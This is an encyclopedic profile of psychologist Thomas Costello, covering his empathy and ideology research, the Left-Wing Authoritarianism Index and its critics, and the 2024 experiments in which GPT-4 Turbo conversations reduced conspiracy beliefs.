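# Thomas Costello: from the psychology of authoritarianism to the study of AI persuasion

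## Costello's career and his training at Emory

Thomas Costello is an American psychologist who studies where political and social beliefs come from and why they change. His best-known work is a set of experiments, published in *Science* in 2024, in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot built on a large language model. Their belief fell by 20% on average, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Debunker chatbot makes a splash, spurs debate*, although earlier research had suggested that such beliefs hardly change.

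Costello earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy at Binghamton University in 2016 and began doctoral training in clinical psychology at Emory University in Atlanta the same year. Emory awarded him a master's degree in 2018 and a doctorate in 2022. At Emory, he and his colleagues built the Left-Wing Authoritarianism Index, a questionnaire that measures authoritarianism directed against the established hierarchy. He was a postdoctoral fellow at MIT from 2022 to 2024 and then became an assistant professor of psychology at American University in Washington. He taught research methods there in the autumn of 2024, according to the university's profile *Thomas Costello*.

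Costello (2025) announced in a social media post on 30 May that he would move to Carnegie Mellon University that summer. He is now an assistant professor in its Department of Social and Decision Sciences. The university's profile *Thomas Costello* also lists him as affiliated faculty at its Human-Computer Interaction Institute and as a research affiliate at MIT's Sloan School of Management. Some profiles are out of date. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of research, still places him at American University in its profile *Thomas Costello*.

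His awards include two for his dissertation research and a Rising Star award from the Association for Psychological Science. The *Science* paper has since won the American Association for the Advancement of Science's Newcomb Cleveland Prize, as Bittel reports in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*.

### Clinical training under Scott Lilienfeld

Clinical psychologists study mental disorders and how to assess and treat them. Personality psychologists study individual differences, the lasting ways in which people differ, such as traits, abilities and attitudes. The two fields overlap in the study of personality disorders, and both depend heavily on measurement. Researchers cannot observe a trait like callousness directly, so they have to infer it from people's behaviour or their answers to questions.

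Costello's adviser, Scott Lilienfeld, worked in the overlap between the two fields. He had been at Emory since 1994, according to The Emory Wheel's *Emory community mourns loss of renowned psychology professor Scott Lilienfeld*. The New York Times' *Scott Lilienfeld, Psychologist Who Questioned Psychology, Dies at 59* says he spent his career trying to understand psychopathy, a cluster of traits that includes callousness, superficial charm and a lack of guilt, and exposing pseudoscience within psychology. His targets included projective tests, in which a patient interprets an ambiguous picture such as an inkblot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Clinical Psychological Science Editor Scott O. Lilienfeld (1960-2020)* credits his critiques with changing how clinicians and courts regard these tests.

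Costello joined Emory to work with Lilienfeld, and by 2021 he was planning a career in political psychology, as Clark (2021) reports in *Left-wing authoritarians share key psychological traits with far right, Emory study finds*. His first projects were about psychopathy. In May 2017, towards the end of his first year, Costello, Watts and colleagues (2017) presented the conference poster *Examining the Role of Psychopathy-Related Traits in Predicting Sexual Objectification Perpetration*. They had adapted an existing questionnaire to measure how often respondents objectified other people, and found that psychopathic traits moderately to strongly predicted this behaviour. *Psychopathy and Pride* (2018) started from the observation that people with psychopathic traits do not always become chronic offenders. It tested the psychologist David Lykken's hypothesis about how fearlessness relates to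 both helpful and harmful conduct.

Exaly's *Thomas H Costello* (2024) lists 24 of his publications. Six concern psychopathy, and others deal with empathy and with intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong. A 2021 paper, three years before the *Science* experiments, examined which personality traits and psychological symptoms are associated with conspiracy beliefs.

Lilienfeld died of pancreatic cancer on 30 September 2020, two years before Costello finished his doctorate. "We were astonishingly lucky to have known him," Costello, Bowes and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Clarifying the Structure and Nature of Left-Wing Authoritarianism*, on which Lilienfeld is the last author.

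### Scales and correlations

This training led to a comparison of two empathy questionnaires, published in the journal *Assessment* in 2020. Costello was the second of its six authors and Lilienfeld the last. It is the second most cited paper on Exaly's list, and it uses most of the statistical tools that Costello's later research relies on.

The older questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, dates from 1983 and is the most widely used in research. It measures empathic concern, perspective taking, fantasy (absorption in fictional characters' feelings) and personal distress (unease in tense situations). The newer one, the Affective and Cognitive Measure of Empathy, came out in 2016. Its designers wanted a measure more closely tied to aggression and cruelty, since scores on earlier questionnaires were surprisingly weakly related to aggression. The team gave both to 401 adults recruited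 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, along with questionnaires on psychopathy, sadism, narcissism and general personality.

All of these are self-report scales, in which respondents rate a set of statements by number. Suppose a scale has four statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A respondent gives 6, 5 and 7 to three statements such as "I enjoy making others happy", and 2 to a fourth that expresses the opposite, such as "I am coldhearted toward the feelings of others". The researcher reverses the last rating by subtracting it from 8, which gives 6, and then averages the four ratings to get a score of 24 / 4 = 6.

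Such a score depends on people describing themselves accurately, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measuring Empathy* points out that many things can interfere with that. The problem is worst for cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others feel, because people's estimates of this ability do not reliably match their performance on tests. Costello and his co-authors gave no such tests, so they advised against treating either questionnaire as a measure of the ability itself.

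Researchers usually test whether a scale measures empathy by checking whether its scores relate to other measures as theory predicts. A correlation, written *r*, expresses how closely two sets of scores move together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to +1. Suppose three people score 1, 2 and 3 on empathy. If they score 3, 2 and 1 on sadism, the correlation is −1, a perfect inverse relation. If they score 3, 1 and 2, it is −0.5, because higher empathy still tends to go with lower sadism, but less consistently. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, which is 25% in the second case.

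The personal distress part of the older questionnaire did badly on this check. It correlated weakly and mostly negatively with the other empathy scales, but correlated at 0.62 with a general measure of emotionality that includes fearfulness and anxiety. The authors concluded that it measures a tendency to negative emotion much more than empathy. Many published studies had added personal distress into a "total empathy" score, so their results may be seriously misleading.

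A second weakness of both questionnaires was that they measured high empathy imprecisely, though they were fairly precise at low and moderate levels. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in one person's score, rose from about 0.25 at low levels to about 0.7 at the top, on a scale where most people fall between −2 and +2. At the top, someone who scores 2 could plausibly have a true level between about 0.6 and 3.4. A researcher would therefore struggle to rank highly empathic nurses or counsellors.

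### Factor analysis

Both questionnaires have subscales, and a designer needs evidence that the statements in each subscale belong together. Factor analysis can provide it by using the correlations among all the statements to identify a smaller number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that could have produced those correlations. Each statement has a loading on each factor, which indicates how strongly the two are related.

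Suppose statements A and B load 0.8 and 0.7 on one factor, C and D load 0.8 and 0.7 on another, and the two factors are independent. A and B should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, as should C and D, while A and C should not correlate. An analyst who finds this pattern in real answers has reason to score two subscales instead of one. Researchers can derive the factors from the data, which is called exploratory factor analysis, or specify them beforehand and measure how well the predicted correlations fit the observed ones, which is called confirmatory factor analysis.

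The newer empathy questionnaire was supposed to have three factors. A model with those three factors scored 0.90 on an index of fit where 1 is the best possible value, and there were other signs of poor fit. The score rose to 0.98 when the team added two factors unrelated to empathy, one for positively worded statements and one for reverse-worded statements. The same addition raised the older questionnaire's score from 0.87 to 0.95. People's answers therefore depended partly on how a statement was phrased. Careless reading could explain this, but so could a real difference in personality, because agreeing that one is unempathic is not quite the same as denying that one is empathic. The team could not tell from the data which explanation was right.

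### Controlling for a third variable

Because the two questionnaires overlap, the study also tested whether the newer one was useful to a researcher who already had the older one. It used multiple regression, which predicts an outcome from several scores at once. If the older scales account for 30% of the variation in a callousness score, for example, and both sets together account for 43%, the newer scales have added 13 percentage points. The newer scales did add an average of 13 points across seven outcomes such as meanness and sadism, even without their most hostile subscale, which contains statements like "I get a kick out of making other people feel stupid". Adding the older scales to the newer ones gained only about 3 points on average. The older questionnaire did better on one outcome, a measure of passive emotional detachment, where it added 14 points.

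Regression also lets a researcher control for a third variable, which means estimating how two things are related among people who are alike on that variable. This usually weakens the relation, but Costello and his adviser studied a case in which it strengthened one relation and reversed another. In *Social and Economic Political Ideology Consistently Operate as Mutual Suppressors* (2021), Costello and Lilienfeld separated social conservatism, which concerns tradition and moral norms, from economic conservatism, which is opposition to redistribution and regulation.

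An invented example shows how a reversal can happen. Suppose that a score for mental rigidity correlates 0.40 with social conservatism and 0.20 with economic conservatism, and that the two kinds of conservatism correlate 0.70 with each other. On the face of it, economic conservatives are slightly more rigid than other people. With all scores expressed in standard deviations (the usual unit for how far scores spread around their average), the coefficient for economic conservatism, controlling for social conservatism, is:

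(0.20 − 0.70 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.70²) = −0.08 / 0.51 ≈ −0.16

Among people who are equally conservative on social questions, the economically conservative ones are slightly less rigid. They looked more rigid only because so many of them were also socially conservative. The same calculation for social conservatism gives 0.26 / 0.51 ≈ 0.51, up from 0.40.

Costello and Lilienfeld found this pattern for several measures of rigidity, authoritarianism and hostility to political opponents in three online samples totaling 1,487 participants. They suggested that many people adopt "liberal" or "conservative" as a package, which hides the differences between the two dimensions. The paper later became a chapter of Costello's dissertation, *The Divergent Foundations of Social and Economic Political Ideology* (2022).

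The adjusted figures warrant some caution because the two kinds of conservatism correlated 0.81 in the third sample. Only about a third of the variation in either one was independent of the other (1 − 0.81² ≈ 0.34), so the adjusted figures depend heavily on respondents whose social and economic views diverge.

### Correlational studies and randomised experiments

The empathy study and the ideology study are both correlational, meaning that the researchers measured people without intervening. Such a study can show that low empathy is associated with sadism, but not that low empathy causes it, because sadism might reduce empathy or a third factor might cause both. Researchers can statistically control only for the third factors they measured.

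Suppose a survey asks people to rate their belief in a conspiracy theory from 0 to 100, and frequent users of AI chatbots average 50 while people who never use them average 60. The chatbots may have reduced their users' belief. But it could also be that sceptical people are more willing to use chatbots, or that younger people both use them more and believe the theory less.

A randomised experiment removes this ambiguity by assigning people to groups by chance. For example, a researcher might take 200 believers whose average rating is 80 and randomly assign 100 to discuss the theory with an AI model and the other 100, the control group, to discuss something else. If the average drops to 64 in the first group and 78 in the control group, the estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 16 − 2 = 14 points. Because the groups were formed at random, they should be similar at the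 outset in age, education, scepticism and everything else, including things that nobody measured. Chance can still produce uneven groups, but large imbalances become less likely as the number of participants grows.

In the *Science* experiments, the control participants also talked to an AI model, about subjects such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. David Rand, one of Costello's co-authors, explained in Pioneers of AI's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* that this comparison cancels out any effect of simply having a conversation with an AI. If the control group had done nothing, a fall in belief might have come from the novelty of the chatbot rather than its arguments.

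## Measuring authoritarianism on the left

The study of authoritarianism began in Germany in the 1930s, when Erich Fromm, Wilhelm Reich and other scholars tried to explain Hitler's appeal. Authoritarianism is a disposition to favour strict conformity and the use of group power to coerce or punish people who differ. In *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), the philosopher Theodor Adorno and his co-authors described a type of person who submits to superiors and dominates subordinates. They argued that such people were mainly, and perhaps only, conservatives.

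The book drew heavy criticism, and by the 1970s research on the subject had dwindled away. The psychologist Bob Altemeyer revived the research in 1981 with the concept of right-wing authoritarianism, which combines submission to established authorities, aggression towards outsiders and strict adherence to socially conservative norms. His scale became the standard measure of authoritarianism in general. Because it partly measures adherence to conservative norms, someone who wants a left-wing dictatorship is unlikely to score high.

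Altemeyer wrote a separate scale to measure left-wing authoritarianism and surveyed more than 2,500 Canadians, but none fitted the profile, according to The Irish Times' *Left-wing authoritarianism mirrors far right, research finds*. He called left-wing authoritarianism the Loch Ness Monster of political psychology, "an occasional shadow, but no monster".

The design of his scale may explain the result. Conway, Zubrod and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is the myth of left-wing authoritarianism itself a myth?* that 20 of its 22 statements refer to a revolutionary movement. Few people of any politics want to join a violent uprising. Costello and colleagues add that Altemeyer counted only people who scored above the scale's midpoint. Even a strongly authoritarian person may score below the midpoint when the statements are that extreme.

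### Who counts as left-wing

Costello and colleagues nevertheless took their definition of left and right from Altemeyer. Under it, right-wing authoritarians support the authorities they see as established, and left-wing authoritarians oppose them. The definition does not depend on economic doctrine, so loyal Stalinists in the Soviet Union, who defended the existing order, would count as right-wing. The Weather Underground, an American communist group that bombed the Capitol and the Pentagon, would count as left-wing.

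Earlier theories had made support for the existing hierarchy part of the definition of authoritarianism, which excluded revolutionaries. Costello compared this to studying a disease only in men, according to PsyPost's *Large study indicates left-wing authoritarianism exists*. But his own definition also builds in an answer, because it counts a wish to overthrow the hierarchy by force as authoritarian. Left-wing authoritarians therefore exist if anyone has that wish, and the Weather Underground plainly did. It was still unclear whether such people resemble right-wing authoritarians in other respects.

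The finished questionnaire also doesn't fully match the definition. Many of its statements concern left-wing causes in the United States, and agreeing with some of them means supporting existing authorities, for example university authorities who ban hateful speech. The team's definition counts siding with an established institution as right-wing behaviour.

### Building the questionnaire

Costello and Lilienfeld (2019) presented early results in a conference poster, *Development and Preliminary Validation of the Left-Wing Authoritarianism Index*. The full study used six samples totaling 7,258 people and three successive versions of the questionnaire.

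The team listed possible components of left-wing authoritarianism from many earlier theories, without assuming that they would match those of Altemeyer's concept. The list included dogmatism, moral absolutism, prejudice against political opponents and a desire for revolution. Costello and Lilienfeld wrote statements for each component, added suggestions from experts in psychology, political science and philosophy, and turned some of Altemeyer's statements into left-wing versions. They tried to avoid statements that expressed only left-wing opinion. This left them with 108 statements, nearly three times as many as they wanted to keep.

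They gave the first version to 489 people. They then dropped the statements that worked poorly, and factor analysis grouped the remaining 46 into six factors. Few of these statements dealt with revolution, so the team wrote more on that theme for the second version, which had 89 statements. Six factors appeared again in a sample of 526 people, but only three of the six were stable in a sample of 4,165 visitors to a research website.

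The team then revised the statements and tested this third version on groups of 490 and 622 people. A five-factor model fitted the data slightly better than a three-factor one (0.97 against 0.96, on a scale where 0.95 or more counts as good). But the five-factor model might be less stable and predicted other traits only a little better, so the team chose three factors. The final Index has 39 statements, 13 for each factor, and respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7.

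| Factor | What it measures | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary Aggression | A wish to overthrow the established order by force and punish those in power | "We need to replace the established order by any means necessary." |
| Anti-conventionalism | Rejection of traditional values, moral absolutism about progressive ones, and a preference for like-minded company | "I cannot imagine myself becoming friends with a political conservative." |
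| Top-down Censorship | Support for using government and institutions to suppress opposing or offensive speech | "I should have the right not to be exposed to offensive views." |

In the published version of the paper, Revolutionary Aggression became "anti-hierarchical aggression".

How distinct the three factors are depends on the statistical model. If each statement may load on only one factor, the factors correlate at between 0.74 and 0.85, so they come close to measuring the same thing. The team preferred a model in which statements may load on several factors, which lowered the correlations to between 0.48 and 0.67 and raised the fit from 0.91 to 0.96. They reasoned that all the statements share some left-wing content, which inflates the correlations between the factors when each statement may load on only one.

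### Comparison with right-wing authoritarianism

Across the six samples, the team measured more than 50 other traits, beliefs and behaviours, such as dogmatism, agreeableness and political intolerance. They calculated how strongly each one correlated with the Index and with Altemeyer's scale, then correlated the two sets of results to see how closely they matched. A value near 1 means that the traits most typical of left-wing authoritarians are also the most typical of right-wing authoritarians. The team made the same comparison with a measure of social dominance orientation, a preference for a society in which some groups dominate others.

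In the earlier samples, the match was poor, ranging from −0.08 to 0.44, but it rose to between 0.45 and 0.89 after the team controlled for political ideology. The sixth sample was 834 Americans, representative of the national population in age, sex and ethnicity. In that sample, the Index and Altemeyer's scale matched well even before the team controlled for ideology, at 0.73, and the match rose to 0.93 afterward.

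In the sixth sample, for example, the Index correlated with dogmatism at 0.31, and at 0.50 after controlling for political views. The rise implies that people with left-wing views were generally slightly less dogmatic, which had partly hidden the link between left-wing authoritarianism and dogmatism. For Altemeyer's scale, the correlation was 0.37 both before and after the control.

The improved match therefore supports the claim that people who score high on the Index differ from others with the same politics in much the same way as people who score high on Altemeyer's scale differ from others with their politics. It doesn't show that the two groups are alike overall, because the comparison leaves out differences tied to ideology. Controlling for ideology also removes much of the variation in scores on Altemeyer's scale. In the sixth sample, those scores correlated at 0.75 with social conservatism,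 so only about 44% of their variation was independent of it (1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44).

The control is also limited because people who give the same answer to a general question about ideology can still differ in how radical they are. If the more radical people score higher on the Index, the control will not fully remove the effect of their radicalism, which may be mistaken for authoritarianism.

Some similarities appeared without any statistical control. For example, the Index and Altemeyer's scale had nearly the same correlations with agreeableness, conscientiousness and political intolerance. Their correlations with openness to experience, belief in science and the value placed on conformity differed. High scorers on the Index also tended to be younger and more prone to negative emotions such as anxiety. Right-wing authoritarianism is usually not linked to negative emotion, although theorists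 have long explained authoritarianism as a response to threat.

### Aggression and political violence

All of these comparisons relied on questionnaires, so the team also observed behaviour. They told participants in the fifth sample to choose 11 puzzles for another person, who would win $35 by solving all of them within ten minutes. There were ten easy puzzles, ten medium and ten hard, which took about 20, 60 and 120 seconds each. Before choosing, participants saw a political Facebook post that the researchers had made up and attributed to the other person. A participant who wanted to hurt a political opponent's chances of winning could pick the hard puzzles.

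On average, participants selected tasks that would take 9.7 minutes to solve if the other person seemed to be a political ally and 13.7 minutes, too long to win the prize, if they seemed to be an opponent. Left-wing and right-wing participants did not differ significantly in this.

People with high scores on the Index favoured left-wing allies and punished right-wing opponents more than others did. This tendency explained 9.6% of the variation in difficulty, but only 1.8% after the team controlled for ideology. For right-wing authoritarianism, the figure fell from 8.6% to 0.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the effect therefore came from people's ideology, though the Index still added a little. The team warned against reading much into the result for right-wing authoritarianism, because Altemeyer's scale overlaps so heavily with ideology.

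The sixth sample answered questions about political violence, including the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. The team registered its predictions in advance and reported results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of an outcome double with each one-unit rise in the score.

Each one-unit increase on the Index was associated with 2.26 times the odds of having taken part in violence during the protests. If 2% of people with one score had taken part, about 4.4% of people scoring one unit higher would have done so. After controlling for ideology, the odds ratio was 2.96 (95% confidence interval 1.72 to 5.09). Right-wing authoritarianism did not predict participation.

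However, only 19 of the 834 respondents had taken part in such violence, and only 12 reported using force for any political cause in the previous five years. For this broader question, the ratio was 2.84, or 6.15 (interval 2.45 to 18.40) after the control. A few different answers could have changed these estimates considerably.

The evidence on attitudes rests on more people. Sixty-seven respondents supported violence at the protests, and the odds ratio was 6.55. But this result is partly circular, because the Index contains statements that justify political violence. The protests also served a left-wing cause, so right-wing authoritarians had little reason to join. Costello and colleagues expected this asymmetry. They suggested that left-wing authoritarians favour violence against the state and right-wing authoritarians favour violence on its behalf, such as police brutality.

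### Criticisms and later tests

In *The authoritarian-conservatism nexus*, Nilsson and Jost (2020) reviewed seven decades of research shortly before the team posted its preprint in May 2020. They concluded that authoritarianism is associated with conservatism on six continents, even in studies that used ideologically neutral measures. They found no convincing evidence that it is as common on the left as on the right in Western societies.

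Costello and colleagues say that their results with the Left-Wing Authoritarianism Index cannot show which side is more authoritarian, because equal scores on the Index and on Altemeyer's right-wing authoritarianism scale may not indicate equal levels of authoritarianism. Left-wing authoritarianism could exist and still be less common than right-wing authoritarianism.

In *Both-Sideology Endangers Democracy and Social Science*, Jost (2024) more broadly rejected claims that the left is as intolerant or as prone to political violence as the right. The data on protest violence can't test this, because they relate violence to people's authoritarianism scores and do not compare the two sides. The two sides were equally aggressive in the puzzle task, but assigning someone a hard puzzle is much milder than violence.

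Critics also object that a scale of left-wing authoritarianism mixes ideology with authoritarianism, so nobody can tell which one produces a given result. Conway and colleagues reply that psychologists accept Altemeyer's scale, which has the same problem. They recommend controlling for ideology or studying liberals alone, which separates authoritarian liberals from other liberals. In a series of U.S. studies, they found that left-wing authoritarianism was associated with greater sensitivity to threat, support for restrictive speech norms and rigid thinking, even among liberals.

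Those studies used a different questionnaire, which Conway's group had made by changing the political targets in Altemeyer's statements and keeping the authoritarian language. They therefore support the concept of left-wing authoritarianism more than they support the Index. Costello and colleagues object that a copy of Altemeyer's scale cannot detect revolutionaries. But Conway's group answers that if the left-wing and right-wing scales are built differently, a difference in results may come from the questionnaires rather than the people. Conway's group also criticizes Altemeyer's left-wing scale because a high score requires support for revolution. This criticism partly applies to the Index too, since a third of its statements belong to Revolutionary Aggression.

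Costello and Lilienfeld nevertheless worked with Conway on *The curious case of left-wing authoritarianism* (2021). It examines what happens when people with authoritarian dispositions meet anti-authoritarian norms and sets out what evidence would prove its model wrong.

The most direct challenge to the Index came from the Serbian psychologists Marija Petrović and Milica Ninković, whose work Hedrih (2025) describes in *Does left-wing authoritarianism need to be re-examined?* They built their own scale for a country that once had a communist government and tested it on 546 people and then on another 655. Its scores correlated positively with those on an existing measure of left-wing authoritarianism, but not with general authoritarianism or support for strict child-rearing. People who wanted to censor right-wing ideas tended to be less authoritarian in general. Only the aggressive part of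 the scale correlated with authoritarian aggression. Petrović and Ninković concluded that both their scale and the Index measure radical left-wing ideas more than authoritarianism.

Conway and colleagues had already offered a possible answer to such findings. They argued that supposedly neutral measures lean to the right, because one that critics recommend correlates very highly with Altemeyer's scale. If that is true of the measures in the Serbian study, left-wing authoritarians would score low on them however authoritarian they were. Costello's own data also include a dogmatism scale with no obvious political content, which did correlate with the Index. Dogmatism is narrower than authoritarianism, however, so this correlation answers only part of the objection.

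Costello and colleagues accept that "authoritarianism" may be the wrong word if it has to include deference to established authority. They do not claim that left-wing and right-wing authoritarianism are morally equivalent, and they note that many high scorers may be idealists who want a fairer society.

Troncoso-Tejada, Gálvez-Nieto and colleagues tested the Index on 415 university students in Chile and found the same three factors (*Psychometric study and validation of an abbreviated version of the Left-Wing Authoritarianism Scale*, 2025). Scores were almost unrelated to right-wing authoritarianism. The researchers took this as evidence that the Index measures something distinct, though a sceptic could conclude that it doesn't measure authoritarianism.

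The Chilean scores rose with social dominance orientation, but results elsewhere are mixed. Troncoso-Tejada and colleagues cite an American study that found practically no correlation (0.05). In New Zealand, the aggression factor correlated at 0.34 with a preference for group dominance, while most of the other correlations were negative. These results make it less certain that left-wing authoritarians share a general taste for dominance, as Costello and colleagues had inferred from the similar personality traits of left- and right-wing authoritarians.

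The wording of the Index also limits its use outside the United States. For the German-language version in *Shining the Light on Left-Wing Authoritarianism in Austria, Germany, and Switzerland*, researchers had to change "Wall Street executives" to bankers and "Republican politicians" to right-wing politicians. Short forms of the scale then worked the same way in all three countries. According to Exaly, Costello also co-wrote a paper that used machine learning to produce two brief versions of the scale.

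### The dissertation

Costello's 2022 dissertation is about social and economic ideology, not authoritarianism itself. It examines the "rigidity of the right", the hypothesis that conservatives think more rigidly than liberals. He won the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's Heritage Dissertation Research Award and the Association for Research in Personality's J.S. Tanaka Dissertation Award, according to American University's *Thomas Costello Assistant Professor Psychology*.

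The first chapter is a meta-analysis that pools the results of many earlier studies, covering more than 180,000 people. Costello included several kinds of rigidity, such as rigid thinking styles, poor performance on tasks that require flexibility, and dogmatism. One difficulty was that some measures of conservatism directly measure rigidity, which guarantees a correlation between the two.

He found that rigidity was associated with social conservatism but not with economic conservatism. In most of the countries studied, though, similar social conditions seemed to shape both kinds, which may have hidden some psychological differences between them.

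The second chapter is Costello and Lilienfeld's 2021 paper, in which economic conservatives looked *less* rigid once social conservatism was controlled for. Together, the two chapters imply that the most rigid people should be extremists who combine left-wing economic views with conservative social ones.

Costello tested this on 2,889 people in the third chapter, which he later published as *Absolute Certainty and Political Ideology* (2023). Extremists on both the left and the right were highly rigid and dogmatic. As he had predicted, the pattern seemed to come from extreme social conservatism and extreme economic leftism. Economic conservatives and social liberals did not differ significantly in how certain they were of their political views. He concluded that comparing "liberals" with "conservatives" obscures more than it clarifies.

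## How the AI conversations began at MIT

Costello began studying conspiracy theories at Emory, where he worked on *Looking under the tinfoil hat* (2021), a paper about personality and conspiracy beliefs. Shauna Bowes led the study and Lilienfeld was its last author. The team surveyed 1,927 Emory students and online participants, most of them white, college-educated and Democratic. People who were narcissistic, anxious, depressed or impulsive were slightly more likely to believe conspiracy theories, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *These kinds of personality types are most likely to embrace conspiracy theories* (2020).

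Bowes cautioned in PsyPost's *Entitled people with low humility and low inquisitiveness* that it was unclear whether anxiety or conspiracy belief came first. Anxious people may turn to conspiracy theories for comfort, but believing in a secret plot may also make people anxious.

### The motivational account

The idea that people seek comfort in conspiracy theories is part of the motivational account. In this view, people hold these beliefs because the beliefs meet psychological needs, and they resist contrary evidence for the same reason. In a popular 2017 version, the psychologist Karen Douglas and colleagues named three kinds of need: to understand the world with certainty, to feel safe and in control, and to think well of oneself and one's group. For example, someone frightened by a pandemic may find a deliberate plot easier to accept than an accident, and then has a motive to dismiss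 evidence that there was no plot.

In *The Conspiratorial Mind* (2023), Bowes, Costello and Tasimi pooled 170 studies with 158,473 participants to see how well the three kinds of need predict conspiracy belief.

| Kind of need | Overall correlation | A weak correlate | A strong correlate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and certainty | 0.21 | Wish for definite answers (0.10) | Proneness to delusions (0.42) |
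| Safety and control | 0.23 | Fear of death (0.12) | Belief that the world is dangerous (0.39) |
| Standing of oneself and one's group | 0.25 | Self-esteem (−0.09) | Seeing other groups as a threat (0.56) |

Of the 34 measures of these needs, 31 correlated significantly with conspiracy belief, and Bowes and colleagues concluded that their results largely support the three-part model. But with so much data, even trivial correlations are likely to be significant. The overall correlations account for only about 4% to 6% of the variation in belief. Some of the needs most prominent in the theory, including the desires for certainty and control, fitted the model poorly, and the researchers suggested that such motives may not drive most believers. Distrust and a sense of threat from other groups fitted better. Right-wing authoritarianism also correlated with conspiracy belief, at 0.22.

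The direction of causation also remained uncertain. Bowes and colleagues cite a study that followed people over time and found that conspiracy belief predicted later increases in anxiety, but anxiety did not predict later belief. One would expect the reverse if people adopted these beliefs because they were anxious. However, *Reasons to believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2025), another meta-analysis, found that the links between motives and conspiracy beliefs were weaker in experiments than in correlational studies but still significant, so motives may have some causal role.

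None of this research tested the second half of the motivational account, that believers resist evidence. Someone could adopt a belief for comfort and still give it up when shown good reasons to. To test for resistance, researchers would have to give believers strong evidence against their beliefs and measure whether those beliefs change.

### An experiment that was expected to fail

Costello found that most research on conspiracy theories was about preventing people from adopting them. He told Bittel he wanted to know how firm believers would respond to a mass of information against their belief. But few people know enough about any one conspiracy theory to argue against it in detail. A large language model could supply that detail because it was trained on books, research articles and official investigations as well as the internet.

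David Rand, then a professor at MIT, had spent a decade studying misinformation. When reporters asked how to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory, he would tell them it was basically a lost cause. He recalled on Pioneers of AI that he was "totally on board" with the motivational account. When Costello suggested many prompts for the AI model, Rand told him to pick one and not spend much time on it, because the experiment would probably be "a bust".

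The third author, Gordon Pennycook of Cornell University, studies how people accept false claims by relying on intuition instead of careful thought. He said on Mindscape, the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, that he had not predicted the result either.

These recollections differ somewhat from the official version. In the *Science* paper, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand wrote that their findings confirmed their prediction. A press release from the MIT Sloan Office of Communications (2024) likewise presented all three as doubtful of the motivational account from the start. Both versions could be true if the team designed the study around a hypothesis that Rand and Pennycook thought was probably false. Costello seems to have expected a modest effect. He told Bittel that the effect was four to five times larger than the team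 had expected, so they re-checked all the data.

The hypothesis was that many believers had never heard a good case against their theory. General rebuttals may fail because people believe the same theory for different reasons. An argument about radiation will not persuade someone who thinks the shadows in the photographs show that the moon landing was staged.

Rand and Pennycook's research on overconfidence suggests how someone could go years without hearing the other side. In one study, 8% of participants believed that the Sandy Hook school massacre had been staged. On average, they thought that 61% of others agreed with them, Pennycook said on Mindscape. Rand attributes this to friends and relatives who would rather change the subject than argue, which the believer takes for agreement. The finding also fits badly with the idea that people adopt conspiracy theories to feel unique.

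### The 2024 experiments

The first experiment took place in January 2024. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's most advanced model, condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated their belief in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only those who rated it 50 or above, which left 2,190 participants across both experiments.

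The researchers randomly assigned 60% of the participants to discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo and 40% to a control conversation with it on an unrelated subject. For the first group, the researchers gave the model each participant's explanation and rating and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the participant to give up the belief. The model had no internet access. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average, although the model's replies often ran to hundreds of words. All participants knew that they were talking to an AI model. Afterwards they rated the same sentence again.

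Rand described one of these conversations on Pioneers of AI. A participant was completely certain that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. The participant pointed out that World Trade Center Building 7 collapsed although no plane had hit it, and that President Bush kept reading to schoolchildren after hearing the news. The model answered that debris from one of the towers had hit the building and set it on fire, and that Bush had been trying to avoid a panic. The participant then asked about reports of a controlled demolition. The model replied that the apparent explosions were the sound of floors collapsing onto one another, and that nobody could have spent months preparing a demolition unnoticed. The participant's belief fell from 100 to 40.

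Rand called this a particularly good result. Across the first experiment, belief fell by 21% of its starting value after the AI dialogue and by 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the 100-point scale. About 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. This is why people often say that one in four stopped believing, though a rating just below 50 means doubt more than rejection.

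Participants in the first experiment had started by rating a list of 15 well-known conspiracy theories. The second experiment left out the list, in case it had prompted people to name a theory they hardly cared about. It also blocked copying and pasting, so that participants could not easily use a chatbot to write their answers. Belief fell by 19%, or 12.3 points more than in the control group.

The team contacted participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in their belief since the conversation ended. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

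The experiments also tested several limits of the effect:

- **Strongly held beliefs.** The effect was smaller, 5.8 points, among people who rated the theory as extremely important to their view of the world. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 11.4, so the true effect in this group could be close to zero.
- **Political theories.** The effect was 10.6 points for claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election and 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19.
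- **Other conspiracy theories.** Participants' belief in theories that they accepted but had not discussed fell by 9.4 points, compared with 3.3 in the control group.
- **True conspiracies.** About 1% of participants named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control programme. The conversations did not significantly reduce belief in these, but the group was too small for a precise estimate.

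A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true and one as misleading. The sample covered 11 types of conspiracy theory but was a small part of what the model wrote.

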